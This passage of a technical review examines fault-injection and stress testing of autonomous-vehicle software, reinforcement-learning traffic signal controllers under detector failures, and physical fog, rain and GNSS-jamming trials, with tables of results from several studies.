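| Real vehicle missing | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated by a fixed angle | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

At this junction, losing information about a vehicle was therefore worse than receiving it late or with the wrong position. A fault's settings mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the layout of the test, including the direction of traffic. The ranking in the table might well change at a different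 junction.

The distance results are harder to accept than the collision results. In half of the injection settings, the software decided at the start of each run whether to activate a hallucination for the whole run. The probability was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so about 18% of these runs should have contained one. Yet the average closest distance across all of these runs fell by 1.73 metres. Even if every active hallucination had reduced the distance to zero, the average would have fallen by only about 1.57 metres. Either the hallucinations were active more often than the paper describes, or something else differed between the two groups of runs. The collision odds follow a more plausible pattern, with no significant change at probabilities of 1% and 5% and an 8.5-fold increase at 50%. The paper recommends that later studies report how often the faults were actually active.

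### Tests on the real onboard computer

A simulation that runs entirely on a workstation can miss faults that depend on the car's own computer, such as a processor that falls behind schedule. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the driving software on the real onboard computer and simulates only the surroundings. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses this kind of test. A workstation running CARLA sends camera images to a small Nvidia computer designed for vehicles and robots, which returns driving commands 100 times a second.

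The bench can inject three main kinds of fault. It can delay the timestamps on sensor data, and if the delay is longer than the perception software tolerates, the frame counts as lost. It can shift a sensor's recorded position or angle to imitate a mounting that has been knocked out of place. It can also flip bits in processor registers and let the error spread through later calculations.

The effect of lost camera frames depended heavily on the manoeuvre. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, the share of runs completed successfully was:

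| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

At ten frames a second, a 10% loss removes about one frame per second. The effect was barely noticeable when the car followed another vehicle, but overtaking failed almost half the time. A company that tested only car-following would conclude that its system tolerates lost frames well. Yuan and Kurdahi don't say how many runs they used to calculate each percentage, though the percentages are consistent with 240.

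Bit flips did the least damage in the perception module and the most in the control module, whose output goes straight to the steering and pedals. This fits the DriveFI search, in which throttle values and the inputs to the speed and steering controller made up more than 40% of the dangerous faults. The paper reports no success rates for misaligned sensors.

FaultGene is a language model that takes an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and writes a program that reproduces the fault's effects in CARLA. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 pairs of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For the modular system, about 89% of its programs compiled and ran, compared with about 55% for a model without the extra training. They estimate that it cuts preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. In a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, the total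 time would fall from 440 hours to 203, of which the runs themselves take 200.

The manoeuvres and modules ranked in much the same order in the generated tests as in the hand-made ones, but the success rates differed. With 10% of frames lost, the overtaking success rate was 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% in the hand-made ones. FaultGene is therefore more useful for finding weak points quickly than for estimating how often the system fails.

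### Adaptive stress testing

Fault plans start from a list someone has written. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search algorithm to build a sequence of disturbances step by step, looking for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because a tester can make almost any driving system fail if the disturbances can be arbitrarily unlikely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no software could avoid.

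Adaptive stress testing treats testing as a sequential decision problem in which the search algorithm makes the decisions and the car only responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a car 35 metres from a crossing, travelling at 11.2 metres per second, while a pedestrian walks towards its path. The state is everything the simulator tracks, such as positions, speeds and the car's internal estimates. The disturbance is what the algorithm chooses at each step, here the pedestrian's next movement and the error in the car's sensor readings. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the car react, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a collision has occurred.

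The algorithm tries to maximise its total reward over the run. Without some optional terms that speed up the search, the reward is:

- log *p*(*x*) for each step with disturbance *x*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of that disturbance
- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- −α, a very large penalty, when the run ends without a failure

The formula in Koren and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would favour unlikely disturbances, but their explanation makes clear that likely ones should score higher. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing run has the highest total. Suppose one collision requires three sensor errors, each with a probability of one in ten, for a total of 3 × log 0.1, or about −6.9. Another requires a single error with a probability of one in 100,000, for a total of about −11.5. The first collision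 scores higher because its three errors together are a hundred times more likely than the single rare error.

The search uses reinforcement learning. One common technique, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the choices tried so far and devotes most of its runs to the branches with the highest total rewards, while still trying some less explored ones. It only needs to reset the simulator, advance it one step and read the outcome, so an outside laboratory could test a company's software without seeing the code, provided that the company supplied a version that runs in a simulator.

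### The ACAS X tests

Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then under development as the successor to TCAS. Both systems give pilots instructions when aircraft come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes, and the team searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

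The simulator combined models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. The search could not read or set all of their internal variables, so it chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators. A seed fixes every subsequent random draw, so the team could replay any failure exactly by reusing its seeds. They tested encounters between two aircraft and between three. In one failure, according to Koren and colleagues, the pilots' responses to ACAS X's instructions led to the near collision. A test without a model of the pilots could not have found this failure.

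The team also compared ACAS X with the older TCAS by running two simulators in parallel and searching for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The team reported its ACAS X findings to the developers while the design could still change. Lee and colleagues suggest using the same technique to compare successive versions of a system. For a robotaxi company, it could show which situations a software update handles worse, which an improved average would hide.

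This kind of search looks for the most likely path to failure, but it doesn't give the total probability of failure. Koren and colleagues point out that every other failure can be at most as likely as the one found. This is true only if the algorithm has found the most likely failure, and it limits the probability of each other failure separately. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand different failures at one in a million each would still add up to one in a thousand.

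### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Ordinary random simulation can estimate the total probability of failure, but it needs a huge number of runs when failures are rare. In the earlier example, a camera and a lidar are each unavailable one time in a thousand. If the outages are independent and a simulated car crashes at a junction only when both sensors are out, the probability of a crash is one in a million per crossing. A tester would need about 100 million runs to see 100 crashes.

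Importance sampling reduces this number by making the disturbances more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of the disturbances in a run and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the simulation, each failed run counts with the weight *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*):

estimated failure probability = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

If the tester raises the probability of each outage from 0.001 to 0.1, both sensors are out in one run in a hundred, so 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.1)², or 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing their total by the 10,000 runs gives the correct crash probability, one in a million. The statistical error is about 10%, roughly the same as from 100 million ordinary runs.

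The weights are only as accurate as *p*(*x*), the tester's model of the real disturbances. Suppose that fog that blinds both sensors at once causes one in ten of each sensor's outages. The true probability of a double outage is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. Running a million simulations would shrink the statistical error to about 1%, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of a hundred.

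Smaller errors in the assumed probabilities also multiply. If each outage is really twice as common as the model assumes, the double outage is four times as common. If a failure needs ten separate disturbances, each twice as likely as assumed, the error is a factor of 1,024. The tester also has to make every relevant cause more common in the simulation. If some crashes come from a rare kind of glare that is left at its real probability of one in 100,000, 10,000 runs will probably contain no example of it, and the estimate will omit those crashes without any warning.

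Adaptive stress testing depends on the same model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the current state. If each camera frame has a 1% chance of being lost, ten losses in a row have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and the search will skip them. But if mud on the lens causes the loss, the next frame will probably be lost too. If that chance is 90%, ten losses in a row have a probability of about 0.4%. Testers can correct this by adding "lens blocked" to the state, but they have to know that such faults occur and how long they last.

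### Simultaneous faults and whole fleets

Few of these experiments combine faults, and none of the driving studies gives several faults a shared cause. DriveFI comes closest to a compound test, with a campaign that corrupted randomly chosen software outputs over 10 to 100 consecutive frames. No run became hazardous, although Apollo's greatest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.7 metres, close to the hazard threshold of 0.8 metres. Random errors may be relatively easy to tolerate, because they tend to be inconsistent with one another and the software can filter them out. A shared cause such as fog is more likely to make the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian.

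DriveFI's targeted search injected only single faults, on the grounds that these are more likely in the real world. That is reasonable for a stray bit flip but not for mud, fog or a failing power supply. Nascimento and colleagues used one type of hallucination per run, although their software can combine them. Yuan and Kurdahi injected up to five bit flips into a module but reported these results separately from those for lost frames. Adaptive stress testing combines disturbances more easily because its search can choose a sensor error and a pedestrian's movement in the same step.

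None of these studies simulates a fleet with its servers and remote assistance. The driving studies test one car at a time, and the ACAS X work covers at most three aircraft. Robotaxi companies may run unpublished fleet simulations.

The measures of success also suit single cars better than fleets. In the hallucination study, a car that waits forever at the junction does not count as a failure, because it has not collided with anything. DriveFI does not count a software crash as a safety violation, because the car's backup systems should deal with it. Both choices make sense for one car on an otherwise normal street, but not for a fleet whose stopped cars can block a road. The success rates in AVFI and FaultGene do count an unfinished trip as a failure.

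Adaptive stress testing could in principle cover a fleet. The state would include every car's position, the queue of requests for help and the number of available agents. A disturbance might be a power cut at several junctions or the loss of the mobile network, and a failure might be a street that stays closed to fire engines for ten minutes. Such a simulation could leave out camera images and use a simple model of each car, so it would need much less computation per vehicle. It would be difficult to find realistic probabilities for the disturbances and for how agents and other drivers respond.

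### Limits of the simulator and the fault list

Whether a fault causes a crash in simulation depends on the physics being modelled. DriveFI calculates stopping distance without modelling skidding, tyres, slopes or the weather. A car at 50 km/h that slows by 7 metres per second each second stops in about 14 metres. If a slippery road halves its braking, it needs about 28 metres. A δ of 10 metres on the dry road would fall to −4 metres on the slippery one, and a fault that the simulation classed as harmless could cause a collision.

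Simulated sensors are a further simplification. Nascimento and colleagues add errors to vehicle positions taken from the simulator, so their results don't depend on simulating a camera or lidar realistically. But the results also don't show which hallucinations a real perception system would produce or how often. They warn that their risk figures apply only to the junction and the simple control software they tested. A hardware bench uses a real computer, but its camera images still come from a simulator.

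Another limit is that the results cover only the faults that researchers chose to inject. Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they injected no faults there. They doubled or halved the true speeds and positions, since the software might have detected more extreme errors. These choices are reasonable, but the resulting ranking of the most dangerous faults applies only to the 41 types they included.

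Automated search depends less on human choices but even more on the simulator. If simulated pedestrians can change direction impossibly fast, the search may find a "failure" that no real pedestrian could cause, so engineers have to check each result. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe. Lee and colleagues explain that formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but that it usually requires a simplified model because checking every possible state of a large system takes too long.

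Experiments on real components can show whether the injected faults are realistic. The Kayotee team planned to expose processors to a particle beam and compare the resulting errors with their simulated bit flips. For sensors, the equivalent would be to dirty a real lens or misalign a real lidar, record the resulting errors in the perception software's output, and use them in the simulation.

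## Traffic signal control with failed detectors

Closed-loop fault injection works for traffic signals as well as for cars, because a false detector reading changes the queues the controller faces next. Most of these experiments test reinforcement learning controllers, since one trained on complete data may behave unpredictably when some is missing.

### How a signal controller learns

A reinforcement-learning controller practises on a simulated junction and gradually favours the choices that led to shorter queues. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used a junction with four approaches, sixteen lanes and four phases. The controller observes two numbers for each phase: the longest queue in any lane that the phase serves, and the time since its last green. Its action, every 10 seconds, is to choose which phase gets the green.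 The reward compares the queues before and after that choice:

reward = sum of squared queues before − sum of squared queues now

The paper prints the two sums in reverse order, which would reward growing queues, so its formula only makes sense as a quantity to minimize. Squaring makes one long queue count for more than several short ones. For example, a queue of ten cars counts as 100, while two queues of five total 50.

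A neural network estimates the total future reward of each signal phase, and the controller normally picks the phase with the highest estimate. Early in training, it often picks a phase at random instead, so that it tries options it would otherwise miss. Each training run covered up to 80 simulated four-hour mornings, with traffic demand based on counts from a real junction.

With every sensor working, average travel time was 202 seconds under the trained controller, 300 seconds under actuated control and 341 seconds under an optimised fixed-time plan. The trained controller cut delay by 42% compared with actuated control, but the actuated controller ran on the simulator's default settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used an optimised actuated baseline at a different simulated junction and found delay reductions of 11%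 to 31%. It left sensor failures to future work.

### A detector stuck at zero

Suppose a controller gives the green to whichever street has the longer detected queue. The main road is busy, and 300 vehicles an hour arrive on a side street. If the side street's detector sticks at zero, the main road gets the green whenever even one car is waiting there, so the side street may stay red for a long time. After ten minutes of red, 50 cars are waiting on the side street in a queue 375 metres long, at 7.5 metres per car, possibly reaching through the next junction.

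When a failed detector reports no vehicles, the reported queue stays at zero even as vehicles wait. A controller that keeps learning in service from the same detector would receive no penalty for this queue, because its reward also depends on the false count. The time since the last green is more useful because it comes from a clock. A network can learn to serve a phase that has gone unusually long without a green, whatever its detector reports. The recall setting on conventional controllers does the same with a fixed rule.

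Most of the experiments below report averages, which can hide this kind of failure. If 5% of drivers use the side street and each waits an extra ten minutes, the average travel time for the whole junction rises by only 30 seconds.

### Bursts of failure at one junction

Real detectors tend to stay broken for a while, so Rodrigues and Azevedo modelled each one as a Markov process with two states, working and failed. At each time step, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing and a failed detector had a 5% chance of recovering. Failed detectors reported a queue of zero.

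In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance. If *d* is the share of time a sensor is down, then:

(1 − *d*) × 0.01 = *d* × 0.05

*d* = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6, or about 17%

The average failure lasted 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 steps. In a second scenario, both probabilities were ten times smaller, so sensors were down for the same share of time but the average failure lasted 200 steps. The paper does not give the length of a step, but if it matches the 10-second interval between decisions, these averages are about 3 and 33 minutes. In a third scenario, one sensor or group of sensors read zero for two hours in the middle of the four-hour run.

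Rodrigues and Azevedo ran each scenario twice, once with failures in single lanes and once with the whole queue reading for a phase missing. They also compared networks trained with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one input. The average travel times, in seconds, were:

| Failure pattern | Reading lost | Without dropout | With dropout |
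|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | Single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Short bursts | Whole phases | 355 | 286 |
| Long bursts | Single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Long bursts | Whole phases | 437 | 281 |
| One two-hour outage | Single lane | 223 | 215 |
| One two-hour outage | Whole phase | 241 | 234 |

Failures in single lanes did less damage because the controller uses only the longest queue in each phase, and a neighbouring lane often has a queue of similar length. The length of a failure could matter as much as the total downtime. Without dropout, whole-phase failures raised travel time to 355 seconds when they came in short bursts and 437 seconds when they came in long ones, although sensors were down for the same share of the time in both cases.

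All of these controllers were trained with detector failures. A controller trained only with working detectors became erratic when short bursts of failures began, and its travel times were sometimes extremely long. Training on failures was therefore necessary, but not always enough. In three of the six tests, the controller trained on failures but without dropout did worse than actuated control with working detectors.

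With dropout, the learned controller beat actuated control in all six cases, though sometimes narrowly. For long whole-phase failures, its advantage was 20 seconds, and the results of the ten runs had a standard deviation of 31 seconds. The comparison favored actuated control, which received perfect data throughout, so the experiment does not show how actuated control would have handled the same failures.

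### Missing data across a network

A queue at one signal can block the signal upstream, so results from a single junction may not hold for a district. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) compared simulated networks of 3 and 30 junctions with similar queues and found that sensor failures caused more delay in the larger network.

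The next tests used simulations of Manhattan, with 75 signals, and part of Luxembourg, with 22. The learned controllers had been trained on small, randomly generated networks with complete data. In the tests, the speed and position of 20%, 40% or 60% of vehicles were missing and read as zero. The controllers always received each vehicle's lane, so the fault resembles a lost GPS signal more than a dead detector.

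The team's controller, RGLight, combines learned estimates of the average future reward and of its whole distribution. In Manhattan, as missing data increased from 20% to 60%, travel time rose by 14% under RGLight and by 30% under IGRL, the earlier controller that RGLight builds on. Both still did much better than fixed timing.

Luxembourg was harder than Manhattan. With 60% of the data missing, IGRL's travel time was 10% longer than that of fixed timing, and another learned controller's was 16% longer. RGLight's was still 8% shorter, but that margin is smaller than the variation between runs of the fixed plan. Shi and colleagues also tested a simple greedy rule, which changes phase when stopped vehicles outnumber moving ones. It did better than fixed timing in Manhattan but worse in Luxembourg, where the street layout is less regular. A city therefore can't rely on a robustness result from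 a different street network.

### Blocked lanes with working detectors

A crash or a stalled vehicle can also make a controller's experience a poor guide, even if every detector works. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this in five networks of 3 to 21 junctions. Two random incidents in each simulated hour blocked lanes, and drivers could slow down, change lanes or take another route. The average travel times for three of the networks, in seconds, were:

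| Control method | Synthetic grid, 16 junctions: normal → incidents | Cologne corridor, 3 junctions: normal → incidents | Ingolstadt region, 21 junctions: normal → incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy (serves the most approaching vehicles) | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 302 → 334 |
| IDQN (each signal learns alone) | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 243 → 263 |
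| MPLight (learns from differences between queues) | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 285 → 307 |
| FMA2C (regional controllers guide local ones) | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 253 → 282 |

No method was best everywhere. IDQN had the shortest travel times in the Ingolstadt region with or without incidents, but in the grid it matched the greedy rule only until lanes were blocked, then fell behind. In the Cologne corridor, fixed timing beat every learned controller in both conditions. Nguyen and colleagues consider FMA2C the most robust because its training was the most stable, but in most cases it did not have the shortest travel times. The figures for learned controllers come from their best stretches of training, so they may overstate performance.

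The study also found that training a controller with incidents did not improve its later performance during incidents unless it had explicit information about them. Rodrigues and Azevedo had found a clear benefit from such training at a single junction. One possible reason for the difference is that they always used the same incident, while Nguyen and colleagues placed theirs at random.

### Recent tests with larger failures

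Field data suggest that widespread detector failures are realistic. *Sim2Signal* (Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which 25% reported nothing and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. Its benchmark covers ten simulated networks of 1 to 16 signals in the United States, Germany and China. Each lane detector had a 5%, 20%, 50% or 70% chance of being stuck at zero for a whole simulated hour.

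Dead detectors typically increased travel time less than noisy readings or detectors that covered only a short stretch of road did. Delayed commands caused the largest increases. In those tests, the phase the controller chose took effect 20 to 60 seconds late, by which time the queues had changed. Methods that predicted traffic at the time the phase would take effect eliminated most of the increase in travel time.

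Attempts to protect controllers against dead detectors were less successful. In their 2026 benchmark, Rafi and colleagues tried six methods, including training with random sensor faults. In the sensor-failure tests, even the best of the six often did worse than no protection. This seems to contradict the benefit that Rodrigues and Azevedo found, but the training methods differ. The benchmark's training varied noise, detection range and failures together, and included failure rates of only 10% to 30%. Each benchmark result also comes from one random seed, so small differences between methods may be chance.

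*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varied the share of lanes with faulty detection and the share of vehicles missed in those lanes. The share of vehicles missed affected performance much more. A controller that also received data from connected vehicles was considerably less sensitive to these failures than one that used detector queues alone.

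### Detectors that fail together

In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of related failures. They removed data from the west-facing sensor, which supplied a quarter of the readings, and then from the west and east sensors together. The percentages imply that they did this at every junction in the network. They also tested their own software, MDRC, which uses the remaining sensors and recent traffic to estimate the missing readings before they reach the controller.

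One of their simulated Hangzhou datasets has 16 junctions, and fixed timing gave an average travel time of 496 seconds there. The adaptive controllers took, in seconds:

| Controller | West lost | West lost, readings repaired | West and east lost | West and east lost, readings repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 530 | 318 | 1,187 | 440 |
| MPLight | 479 | 344 | 868 | 395 |
| CoLight | 418 | 383 | 625 | 415 |

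Max pressure is a fixed rule that serves the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. MPLight and CoLight are learned controllers. When both sensors failed, fixed timing beat all three unrepaired controllers on each of the five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou.

The sharp deterioration probably occurs because east and west traffic often share a phase. If only the west sensor fails, the east sensor can still trigger the green for both directions. If both fail, the controller detects no traffic on the east–west street and may give it little or no green time. Two failures on the same street can therefore do much more harm than two at unrelated places. A test that places failures at random will rarely produce such a pair at every junction.

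A controller's tolerance of one fault is also a poor guide to its tolerance of another. In the same Hangzhou dataset, strong random noise raised CoLight's travel time to 982 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for max pressure. With half the sensors missing, CoLight had the shorter travel time.

Repairing the readings helped in every case in the table, but adaptive control still did not always beat fixed timing. With both sensors lost, the three controllers using repaired readings beat fixed timing in 9 of 15 comparisons across five datasets. The repair software needs another system to identify the faulty sensors. Li and colleagues assumed that such a system was available, so their results don't account for missed faults or false alarms.

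The other experiments cover many simultaneous failures, but not failures with a shared cause. Rafi and colleagues disabled up to 70% of detectors on average, but chose each one independently. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's Markov model, all four phase readings would be missing together about 1/6⁴ of the time, or 11 seconds in a four-hour run. A severed cable or a failed server could remove all four for hours. Li and colleagues included a milder test in which whole junctions went unobserved, with 12.5% of the data missing. None of these studies simulates a district-wide loss of communications or a power cut, which would also turn off the signals and could stop robotaxis at the same junctions.

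### Evidence from real streets

Adaptive signals have produced encouraging results in service, but the best-known figures are for ordinary traffic. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, was first installed at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. Its developers timed test drives before and after installation and reported that journey times fell by about a quarter. Alibaba reported that average speed rose 15% in a Hangzhou district where its City Brain system managed about 100 signals.

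Google's Green Light analyses driving data from Google Maps and recommends new signal timings, which city engineers can enter into their existing controllers. By October 2023 it covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, and Google estimated that it could cut stops by up to 30%. A failed roadside detector would not directly affect its recommendations, but could still affect the local controller that runs the recommended timings.

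The developers supplied all three sets of figures. Shorter journeys on a normal day are a benefit, but they do not show how the signals behave when detectors or communications fail.

Li and colleagues took a step towards such a test with equipment at a real junction. Four roadside radars sent data to a computer, which ran the control software and passed its decisions to a commercial signal controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours and delivered a decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles. The repair software, timed separately, would bring the total processing time to about 38 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use.

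However, the team did not disable any radar during that run. They tested the repair separately by hiding half of the 12 detector channels in an hour of recorded data. The software reconstructed much of the hidden traffic pattern, but the team could not tell from the recording whether the repaired data would have produced better signal timings.

### What a fallback plan achieves

Because fixed timing ignores detectors and gives every approach a green in every cycle, a stuck sensor cannot starve a street. The price is longer journeys when the detectors work. At one simulated junction in Tempe, Arizona, Rafi and colleagues recorded these average travel times:

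| Control method | Detectors working | 70% chance of failure per detector |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller (DQN) | 151 s | 370 s |
| Fixed timing | 198 s | 198 s |

Max pressure took 504 seconds with the failed detectors. Even a basic plan with 30-second phases did far better than either adaptive method in the severe failure.

By these figures, an unnecessary switch to fixed timing adds 47 seconds per trip, while a necessary one saves 172. If these two conditions were the only possibilities, switching would shorten the average trip whenever the chance of a severe failure exceeded 47 ÷ (47 + 172), or about 21%. An alarm that was wrong three times out of four would still be worth acting on. The calculation rests on one junction and a very severe failure, and a smaller fault would give less reason to switch. With only the west sensor missing, for example, CoLight still beat fixed timing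 in all five datasets used by Li and colleagues.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Jiang and colleagues that switches automatically from a learned controller to a cyclic plan when the quality of its observations drops. Recognising this drop is the difficult part, because a dead detector gives the same zero reading as a working one on an empty road at night. A monitor can compare the reading with those from neighbouring detectors or with the usual count for that hour, but comparing neighbours fails if they have lost their data too.

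The stored plan must also suit the traffic. When Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated crowds leaving an event, travel time rose from 341 to 414 seconds under fixed timing, but was 319 seconds under actuated control with working detectors. An outage on the night of a concert would therefore delay traffic more than the same outage on an ordinary morning. A city can prepare by storing several plans and testing them with the detectors switched off.

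## Physical tests and exercises on live services

Physical tests expose real sensors, and sometimes whole cars, to bad weather or radio interference, so they can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in a simulation. They are slower and more expensive than simulated runs, and most cover a single sensor or car.

### Fog and rain chambers

At the PAVIN platform, a greenhouse in France, technicians produce fog or rain of a chosen intensity. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* describes a test in which a camera filmed 100 pedestrians, 58 of them carrying objects such as a backpack or an open umbrella. YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, then searched the images for people.

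The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that finds everyone and raises no false alarms scores 1. A detection counts only if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box is at least 50% of their combined area, or 70% in a stricter version of the score.

| Condition | Images | Score at 50% overlap | Score at 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 119,772 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
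| Fog, 23 m visibility | 113,630 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 51,102 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The detector stopped being useful somewhere between 23 and 10 metres of visibility. Even small drifts in the chamber's fog affected the result. The stricter score fell from 0.64 at 24 to 26 metres of visibility to 0.50 at 19 to 21 metres. An operator that sets a visibility limit for its cars needs to know where this decline begins, and a test at a single fog density can't show that. The figures apply to one camera in daylight, without the lidar and radar of a robotaxi.

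The test also compared real fog with simulated fog, which the team added to the clear images using the visibility measured in the chamber. The stricter score was 0.65 in clear weather, 0.56 in real fog and 0.50 in simulated fog. The simulation therefore overstated the loss caused by fog by about two-thirds (0.15 instead of 0.09). This supports the earlier caution about using synthetic weather to estimate the size of a performance drop.

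Lidar loses some information in fog because the sensor's own processing normally reduces each returning pulse of light to its clearest peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded the full shape of the returning light in artificial fog and found that conventional peak detection discards most returns from objects when the fog is dense. Better processing might recover some of these returns, but benchmarks that add fog to finished point clouds cannot test this because peak detection has already taken place.

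Larger facilities can test whole vehicles. The European research project ROADVIEW used a hall in Roding, Germany, that can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour and fog with about seven metres of visibility. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026), the project's software for removing false lidar returns improved object detection by up to 2%. That figure covers only the software, and CCAM does not report how often a complete vehicle avoided obstacles in the rain.

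Artificial weather in a test chamber may also differ from natural weather. According to the Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather?*, researchers at Cardington in the UK have pointed vehicle sensors at fixed targets for more than two years in natural fog, rain and sunlight. Such recordings could show how closely a chamber reproduces real conditions, although researchers have to wait for the weather they want.

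### Trials on closed tracks

A track trial can show whether a car actually stops. In 2021 the US motoring organisation AAA drove cars with automatic emergency braking towards a stopped vehicle while spraying water over the sensors in the windshield. The water came from a reservoir above the cargo area (ABC News, 2021). The cars hit the vehicle in 33% of runs at 35 mph (AAA, *Rained Out*) and 17% at 25 mph (FenderBender, *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*). A windshield dirtied with insects and mud made only a minor difference, according to the FenderBender article.

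AAA kept the road dry, so longer braking distances on wet tarmac did not cause these collisions, and real rain could produce more of them. In the lane-keeping tests, the cars crossed lane markings in 37% of runs in ideal conditions and 69% of runs with spray, according to RK Motors' *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*. More than half of the failures in the spray might therefore have happened without it. The cars had driver-assistance systems of that period, which rely on an attentive driver, so the percentages do not apply to current robotaxis.

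Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. These vary conditions such as lighting, roadside clutter and the other car's heading. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affected one production camera and one production radar. They fitted both sensors to a robot-driven saloon car and compared each detection with satellite positioning accurate to two centimetres. Darkness clearly reduced how often the camera detected the target and how accurately it measured distance, but had no significant effect on the radar.

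The team did not test rain, fog or dirt, because Euro NCAP assesses those conditions with data from public roads. It also did not vary the targets' appearance, because perception software learns from real people and cars and might fail to recognise an altered dummy for reasons unrelated to safety. But relying on one standard dummy makes the scores less reliable. In the PAVIN test, scores based on only two pedestrians varied by about 30%, and bringing the variation below 10% required at least 15 pedestrians.

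*AVD* (2026) reports 50 recordings from a lidar on a remotely operated wheelchair, made in clear air, water mist and fine dust, and with a film over part of the sensor's aperture. None of the 2,025 scans lost the whole area ahead. However, the targets were about a metre away or closer. A car at 50 km/h has to detect a pedestrian much farther away, and mist weakens the signal over the whole distance.

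### Jamming satellite navigation

Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management*, describe two main kinds of deliberate interference with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with a more powerful transmission. Spoofing imitates the signals so that a receiver calculates a false position or time. Most countries prohibit both, so outdoor tests need special permission.

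Norwegian authorities arrange such tests every September on the island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the transmissions. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, describes four test areas, including one for convoys of vehicles that carry small jammers or drive near them. Participants later receive a log of every transmission, so they can match an error in their data to the signal that caused it. The 2025 event had 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to GPS World's *ESA fights interference in Arctic tests*.

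*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), which used data from phones in a car at the 2024 event, reports jamming more than 24 decibels stronger than the satellite signal (about 250 times the power) at distances of up to 73 kilometres. Buildings would shorten the range in a city, but a jammer this powerful could still affect many cars at once. The same trial showed that spoofing is harder to sustain, because terrain, stronger jamming and gaps in the transmissions meant that only some of the recorded positions were false.

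*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes another experiment, which tested software that detects interference. The developers set the alarm thresholds with data from Stanford University, then ran the software on two days of Andøya recordings that they had not used to design it. This is a stronger test than checking a detector on the data used to tune it. A robotaxi company could use the same approach to test software that detects blocked or failing sensors.

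The public record from Jammertest probably favours products that did well. The organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses. They rely on participants to publish what they find, and a company whose receiver failed has little reason to do so. The organisers hope that surviving the event will become a selling point, and they present it as an alternative to strict regulation.

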